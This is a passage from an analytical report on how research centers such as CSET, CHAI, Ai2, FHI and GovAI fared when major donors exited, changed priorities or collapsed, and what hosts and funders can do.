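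How well a funder handles its exit matters less than how much of the grantee's budget it provides. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* reports that when the Open Society Foundations restructured in 2021, they planned to spend $400 million on tie-off grants, with up to 18 months of support for each group. The Legal Action Center, which works on criminal justice and drug policy, was losing about $350,000 a year, or 5 percent of its budget. The next year the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave it $8 million. The magazine Pacific Standard depended on one publishing company and its owner for nearly all of its $3.5 million budget. They withdrew in August 2019, and the magazine closed nine days after the announcement. Unlike the magazine, CSET and CHAI have university hosts, but their reliance on one donor has been much closer to the magazine's than to the Legal Action Center's.

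### Hewlett's planned exit from cyber policy

In November 2014, the Hewlett Foundation gave $15 million each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and Berkeley to start centers for cybersecurity policy. The grants were part of its Cyber Initiative, which aimed to build a field that few other philanthropists were funding, and the foundation's president called them "seed capital". Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley* lists Berkeley's grant as general support for 60 months. That is $3 million a year, more than CHAI's direct grants ever provided but a fifth of CSET's average.

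The Hewlett Foundation first committed to its Cyber Initiative for five years. In 2017 it renewed the program through 2023 and described it as "meant to be time-limited". Grantees had about six years' warning of the final date, and Hewlett kept to it. Hewlett's commitment grew from $65 million at the end of 2014 to more than $132 million after the renewal, and the final total was $163.6 million, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023).

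Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity is the clearest example of a center that outlasted its founding grant. In May 2023, Hewlett gave it another $300,000 for 12 months, according to Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley*, a tenth of what the founding grant had provided per year. In its *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report*, the center thanked Hewlett for strengthening its reserves that year, along with other donors including Google, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network and several companies. Google had pledged more than $20 million for cybersecurity clinics, in which students help local governments and nonprofits protect themselves. The money was for 20 clinics around the country, so Berkeley's share was probably much smaller. The center had started its own clinic in 2018, five years before Google's pledge, so it found a donor for work it was already doing.

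More than eleven years after its founding grant, the center is still running, and its managers are still raising money to keep it going. UC Berkeley's *Deputy Director (0378U)* (2026) advertised the center's second most senior job on a two-year contract, with a possible extension. The duties include winning "new multi-million-dollar grants" from governments and private donors.

At MIT, Hewlett's money went to what is now the Internet Policy Research Initiative. Hewlett Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* records another $1 million in June 2021 for 12 months, as "bridge funds" while the initiative secured long-term funding. At the time, the initiative was taking a central part in the policy work of MIT's large new college of computing. MIT seems to have been absorbing the initiative, or at least starting to. MIT's *Internet Policy Research Initiative*, an undated catalog entry,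 describes the initiative as active, but neither source shows who pays for it now.

Hewlett funded Stanford's Cyber Initiative, which was followed by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, opened in June 2019. It is unclear whether the initiative became the center, but the two were evidently connected: the center's *Securing Our Cyber Future* lists the initiative's executive director as a speaker at an event where the center set its agenda. The center operated under that name until September 2025, and its work now continues, with a broader scope, at the Tech Impact and Policy Center.

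The kind of work Hewlett funded has therefore continued at all three universities, though only Berkeley's center has clearly kept its name and form. A planned exit may have helped, but the centers might have survived an unplanned one too, because these universities are among the richest and most famous in the world and public interest in cybersecurity grew throughout the decade.

### The evaluation of Hewlett's exit

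In the summer of 2022, Hewlett hired the consulting firm Informing Change to evaluate the whole Cyber Initiative. The evaluators drew on internal documents, earlier studies, and survey data that another firm had collected. They also interviewed Hewlett's staff and consultants, a sample of grantees, and other funders. They finished in October 2023, shortly before the program ended.

Many of the people Informing Change interviewed were confident that the academic centers and programs would last, and it concluded that these were "well-positioned to continue". But it said it was "unclear" whether the think tanks and other nonprofits had enough money to survive without Hewlett. That doubt applied to CSET too, because Informing Change counted it among the program's main think tanks, even though it is also part of a university.

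The difference is plausible because a university can pay for a professor or a course partly from tuition, whereas a think tank that writes briefings for officials has nothing similar to sell. CHAI has professors and graduate students, so it resembles the academic group more closely than CSET does. That is some reason to expect CHAI to survive a funder's exit more easily.

Some of the people Informing Change interviewed also criticized how Hewlett had started. They thought other funders would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners early on, and suspected that its large first grants had made other foundations feel unnecessary. The evaluators did not conclude that Hewlett should have waited, because few foundations will risk money on work whose results are so hard to measure. Open Philanthropy's large, growing grants to CSET and CHAI may also have given other donors less reason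 to give. Coefficient Giving now wants more funders in the field, but a main funder that plans to leave would do better to recruit them at the start.

Hewlett offered grantees help from consultants, and Informing Change thought more grantees might have used it if they had known exactly what was available. In 2022 and 2023, Hewlett also made some of its largest late grants, of $5 million to $6 million each, to four colleges that serve minority students. Some interviewees wished these grants had come sooner, because the colleges missed the networking and other help that earlier grantees had received.

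The evaluation's main weakness as evidence about exits is that it came too early. Informing Change recorded what people expected to happen after Hewlett left, and many of those people had received Hewlett's money. It reported no comparison with similar centers whose funders left without warning. The foundation was more confident than its evaluators in *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, writing that the base it had helped to lay "will persist and thrive". But it admitted that it could not prove how much of the field's growth it had caused and how much came from a wave of interest.

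Jaime Vazquez, who co-wrote the seven-part framework, told Grantmakers In Health that funders seldom go back to measure what happened in the medium and long term after an exit. Skillman has commissioned an outside evaluation of its exit, and the Erb Family Foundation asked its grantees for feedback. Erb's *Considerations as We Exit Grantmaking* concluded that exits go better when grantees have time to plan and a say in their final grants. The advice is sensible, but it is based on what grantees told a funder about its conduct, not on a count of which organizations survived.

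Hewlett's exit was less final than its closing statement implied. In October 2024, ten months after the Cyber Initiative ended, the Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $275,000 for 12 months of general support, a little over a quarter of what it had been paying each year for CyberAI. This grant may account for the gift that CSET reported from Hewlett in 2025. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a new program on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, which aims to give $100 million through 2031. The program would have come about two years too late for a center that had closed in 2024 for lack of Hewlett's money.

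### Whether to announce an exit early

The best argument for announcing an exit early is that a center can be honest with the people it hires. A director who knows that the main funder will leave in 2030 can offer contracts up to that date and explain why they end then. The center can also start looking for donors while it still has the money to do impressive work. Stephanie Teleki of the California Health Care Foundation, who co-wrote the framework, said that her foundation sometimes enters a field for five to ten years and tries to say so at the beginning. Grantees told the foundation they appreciated this because otherwise they had to guess.

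Pacific Standard's staff had to guess when their funder would leave, and they guessed wrong. The editor, Nicholas Jackson, said the funder had repeatedly told them that they were exceeding expectations and that it was committed for the long term. Staff who believed this had no reason to look for other jobs or donors.

If a funder announces its exit early, researchers may start leaving as soon as they hear the news. The best of them can find other work most easily, so a center could lose them years before it loses its money. Bell and colleagues think announcing too early causes needless stress, while waiting too long makes it harder for grantees to recover. They don't say how early is too early, and Informing Change's summary gives no figures on how many people left Hewlett's grantees before 2023.

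Researchers may leave if a funder announces its exit, but that is a weaker reason for silence than it seems. They already know when their center's current grant ends. If the funder has privately decided not to renew it, silence keeps only the people who would have left had they known, and they lose months in which they could have looked for other work. If the funder hasn't decided, it has nothing to conceal, and naming an exit date would also mislead researchers.

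A stronger objection to announcing an exit date is that the funder may later learn something that changes its mind. If Open Philanthropy had announced in 2019 that it would leave CSET when the founding grant ended, it would have left in January 2024, about a year after ChatGPT had made AI policy an urgent subject for governments. Davis also describes a program that helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. Open Philanthropy did not renew its grant, largely because the program had placed 58 farmers against a goal of 150. Two of the participating farms later secured another 59 visas. Davis wrote that Open Philanthropy may have left too soon, or that the essential work may already have been finished and needed no more money.

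A funder that announces an exit date can still stay longer. Hewlett extended its program in 2017, and its grantees had no reason to object to getting more money than they expected. A funder harms grantees by leaving earlier than promised, so it can protect both itself and them by announcing the earliest date on which it might leave. But grantees who have seen one extension may count on another and put off looking for other donors.

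The Kataly Foundation, which plans to spend all its money within 10 to 15 years, tries to prevent this by telling grantees that their first grant may be their only one. Each year it tells those with longer grants how much time they have left and whether a renewal is possible. Its director, Nwamaka Agbo, thinks every foundation should give at least a year's notice of a change in direction and explain why it is changing.

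Coefficient Giving could promise the centers it supports a minimum period of notice without deciding when, or whether, to leave them. For a center like CSET, the period would have to be longer than Agbo's year, because potential new donors would need time to investigate the center and its researchers would need time to find other jobs if those donors said no. Two years would be more realistic, and Coefficient Giving would have to guarantee funding for those two years as well as the notice.

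## What happens when the main donor changes its priorities?

A notice period helps only when a donor has decided to leave, not when it stays but wants to fund different work. That kind of change appears to have happened at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle whose chief executive and leading model builders left for Microsoft in 2026. Good Ventures changed its priorities more openly in 2024, when it stopped funding several sub-causes. Grantees of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX lost their donor within days, and Elon Musk stopped funding OpenAI after a quarrel over who would control it.

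### How Ai2 came to depend on the Allen money

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014. It works on AI in general, not mainly on safety, and is best known for its Olmo text models and its Molmo models, which also handle images. Ai2 publishes its models with their training data and code so other researchers can rebuild and study them. Most leading AI companies keep much of this secret.

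Ai2 is far larger than CSET or CHAI. It spent $43.6 million in 2021 and $145.4 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. Donations made up 99 percent of its income in 2024. The filings don't name the donors, but AI2 Incubator's *Our Core Team* puts the support from Allen's estate and other major donors at more than $100 million a year. For 2023 and 2024, Ai2 filed the tax form for private foundations, which usually means a charity gets its money from too few donors to count as publicly supported.

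Ai2 also kept little in reserve, which it could do only because the Allen funding continued. At the end of 2023 its net assets equaled about two months of spending. A surplus in 2024 raised that to nearly seven months, but net assets can include equipment and restricted gifts, so less may have been available for salaries.

Allen's company, Vulcan, funded Ai2 at first, and his estate later took over. In 2023 GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Ai2 was already widening its sources of funding. In 2026 GeekWire reported that Ai2's main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that follows the instructions Allen left.

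Allen's sister Jody is the trustee of the Paul G. Allen Trust, chairs the Fund and sits on Ai2's board, according to Ai2's *About us*. She is first listed among Ai2's directors in the 2024 tax filing. A change in the Fund's plans would therefore hardly have surprised Ai2's board, even if the staff didn't know about it.

The new foundation brought more competition for the money. The Fund began work in 2022 and launched publicly in August 2025 with a plan to give at least $500 million over four years to bioscience, the environment and AI (Halverson, *Paul Allen estate-backed fund launches with $500M in science grants*). All four grantees it announced at the launch work on medicine or the environment.

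Five hundred million dollars over four years is $125 million a year, less than Ai2 spent in 2024. Paying out 5 percent of $3.1 billion each year would provide $155 million, only slightly more than Ai2 spent. The $500 million may not include Ai2's funding, and the Fund could spend faster. But unless it spent faster, it could not fund all of Ai2 at its 2024 size and do much else, so it had a reason to scrutinize Ai2's most expensive work even if it thought the work was excellent.

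### The grant from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia

Ai2 won its largest known outside award in the same month that the Fund became public. GeekWire reported that the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to provide $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million, in money and equipment, over five years. The award funds a project to build open AI models for scientific research. It is led by Noah Smith, a research director at Ai2 and a professor at the University of Washington, and includes teams at four universities.

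The award averages $30.4 million a year, about a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. Ai2 said it would use the money mainly for computing power, so the award does little to pay the institute's roughly 200 staff. Some of the money is also uncertain. AI Analytics' *Research Infrastructure*, a copy of the NSF's record retrieved in June 2026, lists $18.1 million as committed so far out of an estimated $75 million, under an agreement that runs to July 2030. A strict definition of runway would exclude the remaining $57 million until it is committed.

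When the departures began, Ai2 had just secured five years of support for building large open models, the same work the people leaving had been doing.

### The departures in order

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The NSF and Nvidia announce their award; the Fund for Science and Technology goes public |
| About September 2025 | Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and its board chair, Bill Hilf, begin to discuss Farhadi's departure |
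| March 12, 2026 | Ai2 tells its staff that Farhadi and the chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, are leaving |
| Later in March 2026 | News breaks that Microsoft is hiring Farhadi, Lebrecht and the research leaders Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna |
| May 2026 | The number of former Ai2 staff known to be at Microsoft reaches at least ten |
| June 2026 | Nathan Lambert, who worked on training the Olmo models, leaves to work independently |

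Hilf told GeekWire in March that the talks with Farhadi had lasted about six months. Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf added that all of Ai2's 2026 programs were fully funded, and that Farhadi had wanted to ensure this before stepping down. Peter Clark, who had been at Ai2 since its founding, became interim chief executive for the second time.

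Along with the news of the Microsoft hires, GeekWire cited unnamed people with knowledge of the situation who said that the Fund was moving away from giving Ai2 an overall sum each year and would instead consider proposals. In effect, Ai2 would go from general support to project grants. The same people expected the Fund to favor practical uses of AI over building open foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others can build on. GeekWire concluded that the change helped explain why researchers who build models were leaving.

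The Fund's spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the Fund was still developing its wider program strategies. This did not rule out a change in funding, because Ai2 could keep its mission while the Fund changed how it paid for the work. But the reply may also mean that the Fund had not decided how much model building to support.

In May, GeekWire named six more researchers who had joined Microsoft: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. They and the earlier four made up about 5 percent of Ai2's staff, and Ai2 described the losses as "a small number of departures". But GeekWire reported that they included the core of the Olmo effort. Hajishirzi had helped lead both Olmo and the NSF project. Ai2 could hardly replace the group by hiring ten good engineers, because much of what its members knew was how to train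 a large model together on a nonprofit's budget.

### Why they may have left

Hilf said the reason was cost. It was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit," he said, and the board had to ask whether keeping pace was the best use of philanthropic money. That reason would apply even if the Fund had not changed its priorities. If the Fund had offered Ai2 the same $100 million or more every year, a researcher who wanted to train the largest models would still have had to go to a company.

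Microsoft was also recruiting hard. It formed its Superintelligence team in November 2025 and hired researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as well. Those companies didn't depend on a donor whose support was wavering, so Microsoft could evidently attract researchers who didn't have that reason to leave. Pay may have mattered less than it would at a university center, because Ai2 already paid well. Hajishirzi earned $633,225 in 2023 and Farhadi about $2.1 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. Microsoft could offer more computing power and more money.

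Lambert is the only researcher who has described leaving at any length. In *Farewell Ai2*, published in Interconnects, he recalled that after the release of Olmo 3 "it was clear that some changes were coming" and that he never got another large project in his specialty started. He did not attribute this to the Fund. He referred to a "rebuild" at Ai2 but also wrote that the institute had plenty of resources for important research. He had come close to taking an industry job, and thought that many scientists were moving to companies for money and out of fear of missing out.

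These explanations overlap. If a funder signals that it would rather pay for climate models than for the next Olmo, an offer from Microsoft becomes more attractive. Hilf asked whether philanthropic money should go to frontier models. The Fund was reportedly asking much the same question, and Jody Allen sat on the board that had to answer it.

The researchers left during a year that Ai2 had fully funded, so they did not lose their jobs because the donor had cut the budget. The Fund's plans could still have influenced them through what they expected from 2027 onward.

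The order of events does not show whether the Fund's plans caused anyone to leave. Farhadi's talks with Hilf began about six months before the funding change became public. He may have been leaving anyway, or he may have been reacting to the change, since a chief executive would normally hear about it long before a reporter did. The researchers whom GeekWire named all worked on models, which is consistent with the Fund having lost interest in models, but also with Microsoft recruiting the people it most wanted.

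A comparison with Ai2's applied teams would be more useful, but no public figures allow it. If the people who work on climate or conservation had equally good offers from companies and mostly stayed, the Fund's preferences would look more important. Ai2 would probably have lost some of these people to industry anyway, and doubts about future funding probably made it harder to keep the rest.

### Ai2 at the end of 2026

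Clark was still interim chief executive in late August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, and Ai2 does not appear to have announced a permanent one since. In March, Hilf said the board wanted someone with scientific depth, experience running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and that few people have all three.

The institute is still building open models. GeekWire reported that in May Ai2 began using a large computing cluster near Austin, the first major result of the NSF and Nvidia award. Ai2 also continued to advertise for engineers to train its flagship models, in the job posting *Senior Research Engineer, Olmo + Molmo*. In October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large models that use only part of their network for each input. The first major model from the NSF project is due in early 2027, about 18 months after the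 August 2025 announcement. It will be the best test so far of whether the rebuilt team can do what the old one did.

Much of Ai2's other news has been about applications. Ai2's *Newsletter archive* for 2026 features robots, cancer research and climate modeling alongside open language models. In November, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of Ai2's weather models into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*). That would have covered less than three weeks of Ai2's spending in 2024. This mix of work would suit the Fund if it does prefer practical uses, but it is weak evidence that the funding change has altered Ai2's research, because Ai2 was already working on climate and conservation before the change.

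The Fund's behavior fits the report somewhat better. Fund for Science and Technology's *Focus Areas* calls its AI program "AI-for-good" and describes AI as a tool for improving the health of the planet and its people. It mentions only at the end that the foundation also funds Ai2. Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* describes a new program, which the Fund backed in 2026, to build AI tools for designing biological systems. Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute as a separate bioscience organization, so Ai2 may now have to compete with a sister institute for AI money. The Fund may still take risks even if it prefers applied work. Its chief executive, Lynda Stuart, told Halverson that it was willing to pay for early and risky ideas and was planning as far as ten years ahead.

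Ai2 is also looking for other funding. Its job notice for a *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* describes a "reinvigorated partnerships function". The new manager will judge possible partnerships partly by whether they pay for work that Ai2 already wants to do. This is a sensible test for any center moving from general support to project grants, since it can easily fill its budget with projects that leave no time for its own research.

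Hilf's guarantee in March covered only 2026. Neither Ai2 nor the Fund has said publicly how much the Fund will provide in 2027 or what the money will be for.

### Good Ventures' exits from some sub-causes

Good Ventures was more open about its change of mind in 2024. The sub-causes it stopped funding had received less than 5 percent of its yearly giving. They included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, the possible welfare of AI systems, and some of the rationality community. The rationality movement is concerned with better reasoning, and many early AI safety researchers took part in it.

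Dustin Moskovitz gave his reasons in comments on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism. He said that time, energy and reputation, as well as money, limited what he and Cari Tuna could support. Unpopular or controversial grants used up all of these, and he wanted to concentrate on fewer areas. He chose not to explain each decision because he expected critics to use further details against him.

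That is understandable, but it left grantees in a difficult position. A center can respond to a complaint about its research by improving the research, but it can do very little about a donor who is tired of defending the whole area. If it doesn't know which part of its work caused the trouble, it can't offer to drop that part. It also has to explain the loss to other donors without knowing the full reason.

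The sub-causes were a few percent of Good Ventures' giving, but Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the recipients, had to replace much of its budget. Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum that has been important to AI safety since the field's early days, and a conference venue in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had been one of its largest funders. At the end of 2024, Lightcone appealed to the public for about $3 million to get through the following year, and it survived.

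Good Ventures partly reversed its decision in October 2025, more than a year after announcing it. Open Philanthropy's known exit grants provided a year of funding or less, so a recipient could have closed before the donor came back, which supports the case for making such grants long. The reversal also shows why a center should stay on good terms with a funder that has left.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

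FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million in grants and investments. On November 10, 2022, the fund's whole team resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Grantees had no useful warning. Some had hired people or signed leases because they expected grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid. Open Philanthropy invited affected organizations to apply for help, but paused most new commitments in the same areas while it worked out how much it could afford now that the field's total funding had suddenly shrunk.

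Grantees also risked having to return money they had already received. American bankruptcy law can let an estate recover gifts that a company made in the two years before it failed, if the company was already insolvent at the time. This can apply even to recipients who did nothing wrong. FTX's new managers asked for donations back within weeks of the bankruptcy and later pursued some recipients in court.

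AI safety groups were among those affected. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, decided to return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. In October 2023, FTX's estate sought information about $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Open Philanthropy's exit grant to the center, made the same month, was less than a third of that amount. The estate also pursued Lightcone over several million dollars at about the time that Lightcone was losing new funding from another donor.

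Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX companies in 2022.

After November 2022, a Future Fund grantee had to write off the money the fund had promised and set aside some of its cash, perhaps for years, without knowing how much FTX's bankruptcy estate would demand. The usual measure of runway would not have shown this risk. A center that gets a large gift from a new fortune has good reason to ask where the fortune is invested, even if the donor is sincerely committed to the cause.

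### Elon Musk and OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and Elon Musk was one of its founders and most important early donors. By OpenAI's count, he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, which puts his share at less than a third. OpenAI also relied on his name and his promises of further money to help it compete with Google.

OpenAI and Musk agree that their relationship broke down in 2017, when OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need far more money than donations could provide. They disagree about why. OpenAI says Musk also wanted a for-profit company, but demanded a majority of the shares, control of the board and the chief executive post. It says that when the others refused, he withheld his funding, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Musk says he had given money to a charity and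 stopped when he feared that his co-founders were using him to finance a startup. In September 2017 he told them by email that he would not fund OpenAI further unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. The next year, OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. The case went to trial in California in the spring of 2026. The jury found that he had brought his claims too late, and the judge accepted that finding. Musk therefore could not recover on those claims, but the verdict did not settle which side had told the truth about 2017 or whether his gifts had come with a binding promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. A donor who cares about such a promise should put it in the grant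 agreement, so that the center can also see exactly what it has accepted.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Warning | Share of budget lost | What the organization did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Some; 2026 was fully funded when the change became public | None known by the end of 2026 | Appointed an interim leader, kept building open models and looked for partners |
| Lightcone, after Good Ventures' exit | A public announcement in 2024, without detailed reasons | Large, since Open Philanthropy had been a leading funder | Appealed to the public |
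| Future Fund grantees | Almost none | From a small part to nearly all, with some past grants at risk too | Sought emergency grants; some returned money |
| OpenAI | A dispute lasting months | Up to about a third of early donations | Found another donor for the short term, then took on investors |

Ai2 had the most warning and had lost no known funding, yet the core of its best-known team left. Advance notice protects a center's payroll, but it also gives researchers time to find other jobs if they think their kind of work has no future there. A donor that wants to change direction without losing them would have to tell them what it will still pay for, and for how long. "Still under development" was probably an honest description of the Fund's plans, but it gave an Olmo researcher with an offer from Microsoft little reason to wait.

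OpenAI lost a major donor during a bitter argument and still became one of the largest AI companies in the world. But it grew by selling something investors wanted, and it changed its legal structure to do so. CSET's briefings and CHAI's research papers are free, and apart from their staff, neither center has anything obvious to offer a company like Microsoft.

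## What can the host university do when the grant ends?

A center inside a university has much less freedom than OpenAI, which could change its legal structure to raise money, because the host university holds the center's grants and employs its staff. The university can close the center, let it leave or take over some of its costs, even before the grant ends. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024, although FHI had been unable to spend a large part of its biggest grant. Cambridge moved the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) into a new teaching institute about three years before its main grant was due to end.

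### How FHI grew and shrank

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the dangers of advanced AI. The computer entrepreneur James Martin provided its first money, which was meant to last three years. The Oxford school that Martin funded provided about 60 percent of FHI's income up to 2016, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, recalls that FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom in the early years and sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills.

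Larger donors arrived after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy soon became FHI's main funder and lists eight grants to it totaling $20.4 million. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Oxford announces Open Philanthropy's donation of up to £13.3 million |
| 2020 | The Faculty of Philosophy, which houses FHI, freezes its hiring and fundraising |
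| 2021 | FHI's largest team leaves Oxford and becomes a nonprofit |
| June 2022 | FHI is back to the number of staff it had in 2017 |
| January 2023 | A 1996 email in which Bostrom made racist remarks becomes public; Oxford suspends Bostrom and investigates |
| August 2023 | The investigation ends in Bostrom's favor, and he returns to work |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts |
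| April 16, 2024 | Oxford closes FHI |

The faculty could shrink FHI without dismissing anyone. FHI usually hired researchers for two or three years, because Oxford made it almost impossible to fire people, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30 percent were offered an extension. Short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates, but they also meant that it began to lose staff as soon as the faculty stopped it from hiring replacements.

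The faculty sometimes agreed to exceptions to the freeze, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history by the journalist Tom Ough. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million over two years for FHI's early-career researchers, and Good Ventures records that this money was to go through the university.

### What the donor could not pay for

Open Philanthropy's 2018 donation to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Open Philanthropy promised £6 million at the start and made the rest depend on hiring, according to the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*. This protected the donor from paying for positions that were never filled. But the faculty controlled hiring, so it controlled how much of the donation FHI could get.

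By January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million of the possible total, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute*. That is £9.4 million at about $1.30 to the pound, leaving roughly £4 million offered but not yet committed. Sandberg writes that much of the grant remained unspent, first because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then because of the freeze.

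The unspent money could therefore include both the uncommitted £4 million, which the donor would have kept, and some of the committed money. Neither Oxford nor Open Philanthropy has said how much of the committed money was left over or where it went. The 2018 agreement is not public, so it is unclear whether Oxford had to return the leftover money. Open Philanthropy awarded $20.4 million, but FHI may have spent much less.

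FHI also had trouble using grants that both the funder and the university had approved. Sandberg describes one small grant for which FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before the faculty made the money available. Early in the pandemic, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. A donor offered to pay for its expansion, but the offer came to nothing. Ough reports that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to use it to hire outside software engineers.

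FHI's staff asked Open Philanthropy to approach Oxford's vice-chancellor about giving them more autonomy. They told Ough that the approach was not well received. Open Philanthropy's only real threat was to stop giving, which would have hurt FHI much more than the faculty, which was already refusing to let FHI raise money.

Open Philanthropy could pay for some things without going through the university. It gave $400,000 through the charity Effective Ventures for FHI's administration. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation* also lists £1.5 million in December 2022 for office space that FHI shared with other organizations. Berkeley's CHAI had similarly used outside money to hire contractors. But Effective Ventures could not renew Oxford employment contracts, so FHI had no staff to use its office after the faculty refused to renew them.

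### The dispute over why Oxford closed FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in its final statement, and nobody involved has said that it ran out of money. Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy" in a statement that the Oxford Times quoted, and pointed out that a philosophy faculty was in charge of FHI's researchers, most of whom were not philosophers.

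Oxford has never explained the closure in detail. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI "after such consideration." In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

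If Bostrom's account is right, both sides thought the faculty couldn't handle the administrative work. FHI's staff blamed slow procedures and thought the freeze was meant to hold them back, while the university apparently found that FHI needed more management than it could provide. By then, FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it.

Some of FHI's people thought FHI was partly to blame. Sandberg admits FHI put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty and misjudged several times how the rest of the university would receive its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that criticized Bostrom for neglecting the university and delegating badly. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom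 thinks it set FHI back by about a year.

Bostrom's old email can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. It could have influenced the later decision about contracts, but Bostrom says the university told him it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The investigation did make a rescue harder. While Bostrom was suspended, the university refused to discuss FHI's future with his staff because it considered this a matter for the director.

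FHI's senior staff considered hiring a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty and leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded. Leaving would have removed their own faculty's veto, but the staff valued their connection with Oxford.

A funder can make this kind of trouble more likely if it pays for researchers but not for the people who administer their contracts. Coefficient Giving's 10 percent cap on overhead would limit overhead to about £1.2 million of a £13.4 million grant. It is unclear whether the same cap applied in 2018. Open Philanthropy later gave $400,000 for administration, which suggests it saw that FHI needed help, but the money couldn't give the faculty a reason to want FHI.

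The Global Priorities Institute, which was also at Oxford and studied how to do the most good, opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. It had published widely in academic journals, and in 2024 Ough had pointed to it as a more conventional institute that had survived in the same faculty as FHI. It gave no public reason for closing, so it could have lost its funding, its host's support or both.

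### GovAI's move out of Oxford

FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had already found a way to continue outside Oxford. GovAI studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. In 2021 its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at the AI company DeepMind. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford said that Dafoe couldn't hold both posts and that GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his university appointment. GovAI chose to leave, partly because it expected much lower administrative overhead as an independent organization. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

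GovAI completed the move within months. Garfinkel, who became acting director, reported that GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 and gained more freedom in hiring and fundraising. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, was its fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing GovAI's money while GovAI had no full legal structure of its own. GovAI said at its relaunch that the team had stayed in Oxford, in the same building as FHI.

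Open Philanthropy could now support much the same work without the faculty's permission. It had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Part of the 2018 donation to FHI had been for the same program, but Garfinkel's report describes new fundraising and doesn't mention a transfer from Oxford. A center that leaves its host can't assume it will keep its old grant, because the university is the legal recipient.

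GovAI has since grown to about the size of FHI at its peak. It had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024, according to its annual report for 2025. Of that, $2.4 million went on facilities and equipment, including fitting out a new London office. A university might have provided some of that space. GovAI also had to build its own finance and personnel teams, and 2025 was its first full year as an independent organization, four years after it left Oxford.

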